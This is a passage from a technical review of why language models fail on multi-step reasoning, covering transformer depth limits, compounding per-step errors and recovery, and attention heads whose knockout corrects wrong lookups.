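*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) turns this idea into an explicit construction for a decoder. In its task, each hop goes from a token to the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token, and then to the token after that. To follow k hops, the transformer uses ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), with one attention head per layer and vectors of constant length. It follows 16 hops in six layers, 100 in eight and 1,000 in eleven. If a conjecture about parallel computers is correct, a transformer whose width is well below k can't do this with depth that grows more slowly than log k. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) proves that the same logarithmic growth is possible with a faster, approximate form of attention.

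This doesn't contradict the theorem of Chen and colleagues. In the pointer task, everything that determines a hop appears in the text before it, so each position can begin work immediately. In their task, the causal mask hides the query's arguments from the positions that would need them to work ahead. According to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, it is still an open conjecture that composing functions generally requires depth proportional to the number of functions.

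One attention head can read from any earlier position, however far away, and the doubling construction above covers a chain of 100 dependent steps with eight layers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), states that each layer corresponds to just one hop, so a transformer with M layers can reliably carry information over only M positions, whatever its width. That is wrong as a general statement, whether "positions" means places in the input or steps in a dependent chain.

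Their own example doesn't need a long relay either. They consider adding two binary numbers, where a carry may have to pass from the rightmost column to the leftmost. But a model can find the carry into any column by looking for the nearest column to its right in which the two digits are equal. If both are 1, there is a carry, and if both are 0, or no such column exists, there is none. In 1011 + 0101, only the rightmost column has equal digits, and both are 1, so there is a carry into every column to its left and the sum is 10000. Attention can perform this search for all columns at once.

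Width also matters, because Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues rule out only models that are narrow compared with the size of the task. In theory, if a layer were wide enough to copy the whole prompt to the final position, its MLP could do the rest. Yuan and colleagues' rule fits narrow decoders on tasks like the one Chen and colleagues designed, but not multi-step reasoning in general.

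### Why the order of the facts matters

Since a decoder can't attend to later positions, the order of the facts in a prompt can change how many layers a question needs. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the limits for a simplified decoder that moves information between positions when they hold matching items. With L layers, it can follow 2^(L−1) − 1 steps whatever the order of the facts, and up to (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 in the best order. Depending on the order, three layers can follow 3 to 4 steps, four can follow 7 to 13, and five can follow 15 to 40.

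A chain of four facts shows why the order matters:

- *Imagine* → Lennon
- Lennon → Ono
- Ono → Japan
- Japan → Tokyo

The prompt gives these facts in some order, ends with "*Imagine*" and asks for the item four steps along. In a three-layer model, the first layer joins the two names in each fact. The second layer combines each fact with any earlier facts that share a name with it, and adds Lennon to the final "*Imagine*".

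If "Ono → Japan" comes after both "Lennon → Ono" and "Japan → Tokyo", it can collect both, so a single position links Lennon to Tokyo. In the third layer, the final token matches on Lennon and reads off Tokyo. But if "Japan → Tokyo" comes after "Ono → Japan", the mask prevents "Ono → Japan" from collecting it. No position then links Lennon to Tokyo by the end of the second layer, and the final token reaches only Japan.

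Tian and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on this kind of task and tested them on pairs that had not appeared in training. A model solved three-step problems perfectly, but accuracy fell to 46.1% at four steps and 25.1% at five. On the four-step problems, accuracy was about 90% when the third fact came after the second and fourth, and about 20% otherwise. Both groups had the same number of facts and steps, so the difference came from the order of the facts.

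This is good evidence that depth can limit a trained network at almost exactly the predicted point, but the network had only three layers. Tian and colleagues focused on small models because the amount of reasoning needed to reach the limit grows exponentially with depth, which makes it hard to train deeper models to that point. For a model with 28 layers, the same formula gives a lower limit of more than 100 million steps, far more than any question people ask would require.

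### The serial depth of a real model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the serial depth of four Gemma 3 models. They call their measure opaque serial depth because it covers only the operations between one readable token and the next.

| Model | Upper bound for *T* tokens | Upper bound at the longest input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8·log₂*T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10·log₂*T* | 6,206 |
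| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16·log₂*T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20·log₂*T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only about 2.6 times the depth. Much of the extra size goes into doing more work in parallel. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their MLPs for each token, may be shallower still. An automated version of the calculation gave 4,096 steps for one such model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, although the two models differ in other ways, including their number of layers.

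A computation that needs 20,000 operations in a row is therefore too long for a single pass of Gemma 3 27B. The figures are less useful for showing what the models can do below these upper limits, because the true depth could be much lower.

Other designs avoid this limit. In a recurrent network, the longest chain grows with the length of the text. If a model feeds its final internal state back into the first layer instead of writing a token, each repetition lengthens the chain by one full pass through the layers.

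### Do the limits apply to real questions?

For a model of realistic depth, the theorem of Chen and colleagues applies only to impossibly long prompts. Its condition, Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), requires a prompt of at least (Hdp)^(16^L) tokens. With 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, Hdp is 65,536. For a model with two such layers, the theorem guarantees failure only when the prompt reaches about 10^1,233 tokens. With 28 layers, the required length is about 10^(2.5 × 10^34) tokens.

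*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) therefore uses the theorem as conceptual motivation and not to predict how real models behave. The prompts in the later proof for hybrid models are still impractically long, at up to (Hdp)^(4·16^L) tokens.

These numbers are so large partly because the proofs are hard. For a single layer, Chen and colleagues' formula gives about 10^77 tokens, whereas Peng and colleagues could prove failure at about 5,300 items on a similar task. Real decoders may well reach their limits on prompts far shorter than the multi-layer theorem requires, but nobody has proved where.

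The theorems also have little to do with questions about remembered facts. Both proofs allow the MLP to be any function, so it could store "Yoko Ono" as the answer to "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" and produce it in one step once attention had brought the words of the question together. A real MLP can't store every combination of facts, but that is a limit on storage, not depth. The theorems apply when the prompt contains the facts, and in that case the newer models that Detkov and colleagues tested rarely went wrong on two or three hops. The same models often failed when they had to recall the facts.

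In early 2024, Peng and colleagues gave examples of language models making mistakes on short prompts, with functions much smaller than their theorem covers. They suspected that multi-layer models have the same weakness as a single layer. But the examples are anecdotal, and the theorem doesn't explain them, because it doesn't rule out correct answers for functions that small.

In theory, a modern transformer has more than enough layers to follow two hops. The pointer construction needs three layers for two hops, and three layers also suffice for two steps of the task that Chen and colleagues designed, even with the functions in reverse order. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers. If a model of that depth gets a two-hop question wrong, the cause must be something other than a theoretical limit on what its layers could compute.

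Theory supports a depth limit for long chains. On some tasks, a decoder of fixed size must eventually fail as the problem grows if it has to answer at once, while a much smaller one can succeed by writing out the steps. The required depth depends on how the steps rely on each other and on the order in which the model reads the facts, so counting hops alone is a poor way to predict where a model will fail.

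For a two-hop question, the depth-limit account has to rely on how trained models use their layers. The constructions use about one layer per hop, but Geva and colleagues found that retrieving one fact takes up a good part of the network. If each lookup took ten layers, a 34-layer model could do only three in a row, and fewer if it identified the bridge entity late. It could then run out of layers on a question that a 34-layer model with different weights could answer. Only experiments on trained models can show whether this happens, because the theorems describe the best possible weights, which training may never find.

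## The case for accumulated errors: many steps, each slightly unreliable

A model with enough layers for every step of a problem may still get the answer wrong, because a long calculation gives it many chances to make a mistake. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) set out this view in *Faith and Fate*, using three tasks that break down into simple steps. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each house and what car or pet they own. The third was choosing numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum without choosing two that are next to each other. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5. The standard method, dynamic programming, builds the answer from the answers to shorter versions of the list.

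### Marking a calculation step by step

Dziri and colleagues represented each calculation as a graph in which every node is a value, with arrows leading to it from the values it depends on. A node's layer number is the length of the longest path to it from the inputs, and the graph's reasoning depth is the highest layer number. These layers are distinct from the network's layers, since a model that writes out its working can use many forward passes for each layer of the calculation.

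They then compared the correct graph with the model's written working and sorted the nodes into four categories:

- **Fully correct:** the node and everything it depends on have the right values, and the model calculated them correctly.
- **Local error:** the inputs are right, but the calculation is wrong.
- **Propagation error:** the calculation is right, but at least one input is wrong.
- **Restoration error:** the value is right, but the calculation that produced it is wrong.

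Suppose a model multiplies 7 by 49 and starts by writing that 7 × 9 is 72. In a slightly simplified graph with a reasoning depth of 4, its working would be marked like this:

| Step | Layer | Correct value | Model's value | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 | 1 | 63 | 72 | Local error |
| 7 × 4 | 1 | 28 | 28 | Fully correct |
| Units digit of 7 × 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Propagation error |
| Carry from 7 × 9 | 2 | 6 | 7 | Propagation error |
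| 28 plus the carry | 3 | 34 | 35 | Propagation error |
| Join the digits | 4 | 343 | 352 | Propagation error |

If the model had joined 35 and 2 but written 343, the last line would be a restoration error.

Dziri and colleagues checked the reasoning steps written by GPT-4, which had seen a few worked examples in its prompt, and by a GPT-3 model that they had fine-tuned on worked examples. Almost all steps in the first layers of the computation graph were fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero in deeper layers. Errors carried over from earlier steps usually outnumbered new ones. They concluded that the models could perform single steps but could not combine them into a correct chain.

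A model that always combines steps correctly but occasionally gets an individual step wrong would produce the same counts. In the example above, one slip produces four propagation errors, even though every later line follows from the one before. Deeper nodes also depend on more earlier steps, so they are more likely to inherit a mistake.

### The 2023 scores and current models

In tests that Dziri and colleagues ran between January and May 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT got 55%. For four-digit numbers, *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4's score as 4%. Accuracy on the other two tasks also fell to near zero as the problems grew.

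Models have improved greatly since then, especially at multiplication. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that GPT-4o still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 coped with numbers of up to nine digits. In an informal test, *LLM Mental Math* by sanand0 (2025), no model could multiply two nine-digit numbers in May 2025. When sanand0 updated the test in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven multiplications, including the nine-digit one, right on all five attempts.

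The improvement depends heavily on written reasoning. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiplying numbers with up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 scored 97.8% at its maximum reasoning setting and 14.2% at its minimum. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but couldn't rule out hidden tool use.

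More reasoning did not make GPT-5 worse, as we would expect if every extra token only added a chance of error. Reasoning models wrote 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single hard calculation. Even at 5,000 tokens per calculation, a score of 97.8% would mean only about one uncorrected mistake that made the final answer wrong in every 200,000 tokens.

Models have also become better at logic puzzles. According to *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini solved 88% of the large puzzles (such as four houses with five attributes each) in a benchmark of Einstein-type problems. On a harder set of puzzles, adding five irrelevant clues to puzzles of that size lowered its accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

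Small models still do much worse as the puzzles grow. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer et al., 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which solved 98% of the smallest puzzles, 86% of medium ones, 48% of large ones and 6% of the largest. A version trained to reason at length did worse, probably because the test limited each answer to 4,096 tokens.

### How small errors compound

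Dziri and colleagues also proved two results about how errors build up, the first for steps that don't depend on each other. In long multiplication, for example, a model can work out the product for each digit of the second number separately and then add the products. Suppose it gets each of *n* products wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and adds them perfectly. The chance that all the products are right is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

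The model can still get the right total from wrong products if the mistakes cancel out. For 35 × 12, it should add 70 and 350, but 80 and 340 also give 420. If the chance of this is at most *c*, then

chance of a correct answer ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ + c·(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

In multiplication, the chance that mistakes cancel shrinks quickly as the second number gets longer, so the chance of a correct answer tends to zero. The formula is the same if the model computes all *n* products in parallel, as it was for the five capital-city lookups.

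The second result is about a chain in which every step uses the result of the one before. Let sₙ be the chance that the value is right after *n* steps, so that s₁ = 1 − ε. There are two ways for the value to be right at step *n*. Either it was right at the previous step and the model made no mistake, or it was wrong and the model recovered. If the chance of recovering is at most *c*, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)·sₙ₋₁ + c·(1 − sₙ₋₁)

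which simplifies to

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)·sₙ₋₁ + c

Applying this repeatedly gives

sₙ ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 − ε − c/(c + ε))

The last term shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer, so the chance of a correct result approaches c/(c + ε). Without recovery, this limit is zero and the formula becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ. The table shows the chance of a correct result for several error rates, assuming the stated chance of recovery at each step.

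| Error rate per step | Chance of recovery per step | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 78% | 61% | 38% | 5% |
| 3% | 1% | 79% | 64% | 45% | 26% |
| 3% | 10% | 84% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| 1% | 0% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 37% |

Slightly more accurate steps can let a model handle much longer problems. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to one half, assuming it never recovers from an error. The formula is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy of each step, which gives about 23 steps at 97% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

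Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers could be inherently limited on such tasks. Their proofs, however, show that any process with a fixed error rate and little chance of recovery must eventually fail, which would apply equally to a person working by hand. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models meet those conditions and, if so, how soon they fail.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

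GPT-4's 2023 multiplication scores don't fit a constant error rate per step. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen. GPT-4 scored 59% on the three-digit problems. If errors came only from the single-digit products, it should have scored about 39% on the four-digit problems, but it scored 4%. Carries and additions also add steps, but the total number of steps would have to grow about sixfold to explain the drop.

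The change was even sharper for fine-tuned GPT-3, which was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even though the training examples included every step of the working. Dziri and colleagues found that the parts of a calculation had appeared more often in the training data when the model got the answer right. They proposed that it was matching familiar pieces of working and had not learned the general method. If they are right, larger problems have more steps, and each step is also less reliable because the problem is unfamiliar.

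Patil and colleagues found that accuracy dropped suddenly in other models as chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications grew longer. GPT-4o Mini solved every problem with up to four steps and none with five or more. They attribute failures on longer chains to compounding errors. But if the error rate per step were constant, a model that solved all 50 four-step problems would be expected to score above 90% at five steps.

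Some steps are harder than others. In *Close enough?* (2026), multiplication accuracy generally fell as the number of carries increased, even for numbers of the same length. A single error rate averages over easy and hard steps, so it can be misleading for problems with an unusual mix.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the compounding formula only as a baseline. It replaces the fixed error rate with a rate λₜ for each step *t*, the chance that the first fatal failure happens there if none has happened before:

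chance of no failure in N steps = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_N)

Sinha and colleagues measured how accuracy changes during a run. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to recall any facts or plan ahead.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, much higher than on the first turn. The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the run continued, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a total that was already wrong.

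They considered two causes: the growing text might make each turn harder, or the model might become less accurate after seeing its own mistakes. To separate these, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes contributed. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 stayed almost perfect with a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of mistakes in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this drop self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

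Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning trained them to get the task right, not just to continue the text. It could also be because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the prompt. Removing older turns also helped a model that didn't reason in writing.

Errors cluster in ordinary reasoning too. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% when the previous step was correct and 8.9% when it was wrong. Some of this clustering could occur because hard problems make errors more likely at several steps in a row. Sinha and colleagues changed the history themselves, so they could show that earlier mistakes cause later ones.

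Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because there are no earlier mistakes to imitate. The chance of a perfect run therefore depends only on the error rate when all earlier steps are correct. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, that rate could rise as the text grew, and self-conditioning made further errors more likely after the first one.

### How often models recover

The second proof predicts near-certain failure on long chains only if recovering from an error is much less likely than making a new one. Dziri and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because a calculation that starts from a wrong number is unlikely to reach the right one by chance.

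In their own experiments on four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size the model had not seen in training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one error in the working. They suggest that the model had memorised some multiplications together with their answers. If so, the final answer didn't depend entirely on the written steps, and a mistake in those steps didn't have to make it wrong.

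*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports what happens after an error in a chain of thought. When the error came early, the model bypassed it 37% of the time, corrected it 29% of the time and carried it through to the answer 34% of the time. When the error came late, the model bypassed it 54% of the time, corrected it 24% and carried it through 23%. Task difficulty mattered more than the position of the error. For example, among late errors with three or four steps remaining, the model carried 38% through on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but 5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

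Models that reason at length recover from failures more often on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined responses with at least one detected failure. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of these cases, compared with 17.8% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. On MathVista, which combines maths with images, the rates were about the same, at 45.9% and 47.5%.

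A more accurate model isn't always better at correcting itself. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 got 66% of problems right at the first attempt and corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model got 94% right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. Its errors may have been harder to correct, since it had already avoided the easy ones.

Checking can also introduce new errors. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a structured method of self-correction consistently helped models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. For models with 3 to 8 billion, the original chain of thought was often more accurate than the corrected version. Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their running total at every turn. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up the available text length, and accuracy then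 fell faster.

These studies measure whether a response eventually recovers, so their figures can't be used directly as the per-step chance *c* in the proof, but they show that recovery is too common to ignore. With a 3% error rate and a 10% chance of recovery at each step, success levels off at 77% instead of falling towards zero.

### Accumulated errors without a depth limit

Sinha and colleagues' running-total task shows why accumulated errors and limited depth are different problems. Each turn required one lookup and one addition, which most of the models could do almost perfectly. The models wrote each new total as text before the next turn. A model that failed at turn 15 still had enough layers for that turn, because the task was the same as at turn 1.

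Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn without writing out their working. With written reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and get the total right at least 80% of the time. If it never corrected itself, that would mean about one error in every 10,000 steps.

A written chain can also contain a single step that is too hard for one pass. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer network learned to multiply numbers such as 983 and 43 by breaking them into simpler products. It got the single-digit products right and could add two numbers almost perfectly. But the last line required adding as many as nine numbers, and the network scored 0% on complete answers.

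The paper attributes this failure to limited depth. That is plausible for such a small network, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can in theory add a list of numbers in parallel, so the network may instead have failed to learn how. Having the network write a running total would show whether smaller steps solve the problem, but not whether the obstacle was depth or training.

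*Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* (UChicago News) describes research in which models with 2 to 12 layers all scored below 1% on four-digit multiplication after standard fine-tuning. The researchers found that training settled on a solution that didn't keep the intermediate results needed for later digits. Adding layers didn't help, and scores that low are hard to attribute to occasional slips in a method the models had otherwise learned. This is a reason to take the training explanation seriously.

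### One first mistake in each failed answer

An error that spreads through an answer starts at a particular step. *THOR* (2026) illustrates error accumulation with the question "Which university did the author of The Hobbit attend?" If a model starts with the wrong person, it can look up that person's university correctly and still give the wrong answer. Correcting the person would also correct the final answer. Likewise, the model that calculated 7 × 49 would have reached 343 if someone had changed its 72 to 63 and let it continue.

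Wrong answers on a test can therefore each have one clear cause without sharing the same one. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems with 32 steps each, has an independent 3% chance of error at each step, and never recovers from an error. It will fail about 623 problems. About 373 of these (60%) contain only one original mistake, so correcting the first mistake in each problem, wherever it occurs, would rescue most of the lost answers. Correcting only step 5 in every problem would rescue about 12.

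To refute the error-accumulation account, a researcher would therefore have to show that the first mistakes in many answers share a cause, such as the same type of step or the same part of the network. Finding the first mistake in one answer isn't enough. If one attention head performed all 32 lookups and caused most of the mistakes, fixing it could correct most of the wrong answers, even though the mistakes were spread across all the steps.

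## The case for one faulty lookup: errors traced to particular attention heads

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) traced many mistakes in written reasoning to a few attention heads. They gave four open models problems that require repeating a simple operation many times. In one task, a coin starts heads up, and each person in turn either flips it or leaves it alone ("Then Matthew doesn't flip. Then Ethan flips."). The model must work out which side is up after 10 to 50 turns. The other six tasks were multiplication, adding and subtracting long lists of numbers, joining the last letters of words, counting pieces of fruit, and tracing two short Python programs.

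The models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and wrote out every step, following worked examples in the prompt, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain why they did worse on longer problems.

### The first wrong token

A response to a 50-event problem can be hundreds of tokens long, too many to analyse head by head. Li and colleagues therefore split each response into hops and looked in each incorrect response for the first wrong token, such as "Alexander" where the model should have written "Ethan". Everything before that token is correct, so the mistake can't have come from an earlier step.

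They then sorted the mistakes into five to nine types per task. One or two types accounted for most errors. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the longest version of most tasks.

| Task | Accuracy | Main types of error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 coin events | 46.2% | Recalling the wrong name | 78.6% |
| 3-digit × 6-digit multiplication | 40.0% | Taking the wrong digit, or shifting a product by the wrong number of places | 96.3% |
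| Last letters of 10 words | 2.0% | Adding a letter to the string incorrectly | 52.1% |
| Folder program, 30 operations | 53.0% | Recalling the wrong operation, or calculating the folder depth incorrectly | 56.4% |
| Adding and subtracting 50 numbers | 41.0% | Recalling plus as minus, or the reverse | 76.3% |
| Counting fruit, 30 objects | 52.0% | Recalling the wrong name | 96.2% |
| Homework program, 20 students | 1.5% | Recalling the wrong time, or misjudging whether it falls in a range | 100% |

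In the tasks that Li and colleagues plotted, these main types became much more common as the number of hops rose, while all other errors together changed little. Many are failed lookups, in which the right name or sign is in the prompt but the model copies a different one. Others, such as adding a letter incorrectly, are closer to failed calculations, so the localised-lookup account fits some tasks better than others.

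### How the wrong name wins

Li and colleagues compared ten correct and ten wrong predictions of the same type to find out why Qwen2.5-7B chose the wrong name. They looked for two groups of attention heads among the model's 784.

Answer-writing heads put a candidate answer directly into the residual stream at the last position. To find them, the researchers applied the logit lens just after a layer's attention step and measured how much of the chosen token's probability disappeared without a given head:

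score = (probability with the head − probability without it) / probability with the head

If the lens gives "Alexander" a probability of 10% with the head and 2% without it, the head scores 0.8, about the same as the strongest heads. When the researchers repeated the measurement with randomly chosen tokens, no head averaged above about 0.06.

Six of the ten strongest answer-writing heads were the same for correct and wrong predictions, so the model doesn't use a separate set of heads to write wrong answers. When the model wrote the wrong name, the right name was still a strong candidate in the two heads the researchers examined most closely. Its average rank among all tokens was 4.33, compared with 2.47 for the wrong name.

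Processing heads work mostly in earlier layers and prepare the information that answer-writing heads use. To study them, the researchers knocked out each head at every token position and measured how far the probability of the model's original choice fell. Removing certain "basic" heads ruined both correct and wrong predictions. Among the remaining heads, almost none supported both kinds of prediction. The researchers call the ones that supported wrong predictions erroneous processing heads.

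Removing the erroneous heads also raised the probability of the correct name. On the ten wrong predictions, removing any one of four heads raised its average probability by about 0.6. The ten heads whose removal helped most were the erroneous processing heads that the researchers had already found. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a name in close second place tends to gain probability whenever the leading name loses it.

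Li and colleagues then repeated the search on the corrected predictions. Of the 15 heads that now mattered most, 14 also supported predictions that had been correct from the start. They conclude that the model has a working mechanism for finding the right name, but that erroneous heads sometimes override it. On this view, the model finds both the right name and a wrong one, and a single head can determine which one it outputs.

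### Correcting errors as the model writes

A knockout is more useful if it works while the model is still generating its answer, but this requires deciding when to intervene and which head to remove. Li and colleagues intervened whenever the model's next-token prediction was uncertain, with an entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) above 0.3. A second, much smaller language model then used the text so far to pick three heads from a shortlist of eight to ten. The system removed each of the three separately and used the token that won a majority vote.

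The researchers trained this selector on errors from five of the tasks, labelled with the knockouts that corrected them. They also ran a version in which an oracle, a detector with access to the correct working, marked where the errors were.

| Model | Unmodified | With the learned selector | With the oracle as well | Share of lost answers regained with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% | 34% |
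| Phi-3-mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.1% | 64.5% | 69.2% | 23% |

The figures are averages over all seven tasks, and some tasks were longer for some models than for others. The largest average gain from the learned selector was 6.8 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-7B. On the coin task, that model's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.4% with the selector and to 81.2% with the oracle, which cut its errors by nearly two thirds.

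Some of the gain could come from giving the model a second try at an uncertain token. The researchers tested this by banning the model's first choice and sampling another token. This helped slightly on the coin task but substantially hurt performance on multiplication and the folder program. Choosing heads at random also did worse than using the trained selector on all three tasks. Training Qwen2.5-7B itself on the correct tokens in the same places raised its average by only 2.2 points.

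The side effects appear small. In a check on 300 predictions that were already correct, most stayed correct after an erroneous head was knocked out. Of the 28 results for the four main models, only Llama 3's accuracy at counting fruit fell with the selector, from 68.8% to 67.8%.

The method also transferred weakly to less artificial problems. On Big-GSM, a set of long school maths problems not used to train the selector, it added 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4 for Phi-3-mini. Removing one head per task at uncertain tokens improved a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by an average of 4 points over three tasks and shortened its responses by about 14%.

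### Overlooking one document out of eighteen

Searching documents for two facts requires the same kind of lookup, and here too a single failed lookup can make the answer wrong. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 documents and questions that each required exactly two of them. One question asks which county Lloyd Dane's birthplace is in. One document states that the racing driver came from Eldon, Missouri, and another that Eldon is in Miller County.

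The researchers divided the 18 documents into beginning, middle and end sections of six each, and varied the positions of the two relevant ones. The distance between them within a section made little difference, but the choice of section mattered much more. Ministral 8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly when both documents were at the beginning, 21.5% when one was at the beginning and the other in the middle, and 18.7% when both were in the middle.

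Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, because accuracy falls towards the level of the document that is harder to find. Some of this drop is expected whenever an answer needs both facts. If the model found each document independently, with a probability that depended only on the document's section, the mixed score would be the geometric mean of the other two scores, or about 23.5%, which is slightly higher than the actual score.

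They then added an instruction that named the two relevant documents and told the model to use them as its main reference. On MuSiQue, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the instruction raised accuracy by 4.83 to 11.49 points when both documents were in the end section. For most models, this gain was larger than when the documents were at the beginning, where the models had needed less help.

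The instruction also tells the model to ignore the other 16 documents, so it does more than repair a lookup. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the gain as an upper limit on how much accuracy the model loses by overlooking the right text. Even when Llama 3.1 8B received just the two relevant documents, it scored only 40.5%. The test lowered all these scores by requiring an exact match with the reference answer, but finding the documents was clearly not the only difficulty.

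This study is good evidence that models overlook particular facts, and weaker evidence that particular heads are responsible. When the researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B's attention with and without the instruction, the shift towards the relevant documents was spread evenly over the heads and was strongest in the deep layers. The researchers also suggest that the compositionality gap is often a failure of attention. But Press and colleagues measured that gap on facts the model had to remember, so an experiment that supplies the facts in the prompt can't establish why models get those questions wrong.

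### Other attempts to repair reasoning from inside

In an earlier paper, *Memory Injections* (2023), Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues tried to correct failed recall inside the network. They asked GPT-2 to complete sentences such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". They suspected that the model had failed to recall the bridge entity, the Great Barrier Reef, so they converted that name into a vector and added it to the output of one layer's attention heads. This raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

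Across two models and two datasets, the best injections raised the probability of the right word by an average of 45% to 424%. Injecting common words picked at random changed it by between −17% and +18%. The 424% increase came on a dataset where GPT-2 Small originally gave the right word an average probability of less than 0.1%, so even a fivefold increase would leave it under 0.5%. Other increases were larger in absolute terms. For example, adding "Abraham Lincoln" to a sentence about the first president to be assassinated raised the probability of "slavery" from 30% to 63%.

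Memory injection shows that the second hop can improve when the model receives the result of the first. It doesn't show which head should have supplied that result, because the researchers added it themselves, to the combined output of all the heads in a layer.

More recent repairs usually involve several heads. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from a run with written reasoning into a run where the model answered immediately. For one subtraction problem, copying the outputs of eight heads raised the probability of the right answer from 8.1% to 72.7%.

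Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, examined why Llama 3.1 8B judges 9.11 larger than 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but answers correctly in a simpler one. Copying layer 10's attention output from the simpler prompt corrected the mistake, and copying the output of any eight of the layer's even-numbered heads was enough. The results table lists a 0% success rate for a single head, but a figure caption lists 100% for each even-numbered head.

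The evidence is also narrower than the reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials suggest. The trials repeated one comparison with no randomness in how the model chose its words, so they count for little more than a single success. Two of the five pairs of numbers produced the error in the question format, and the repair worked for only one of those.

The strongest recent repair changed MLP weights rather than attention heads. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped school maths problems that a model got wrong in the same way, such as problems about averages after dropping the lowest score. They then searched the MLP weight matrices for rows whose removal would correct the answers. Each row computes one number. Switching off 0.26% to 0.74% of the rows raised accuracy on these groups from 0–36% to 76–95%.

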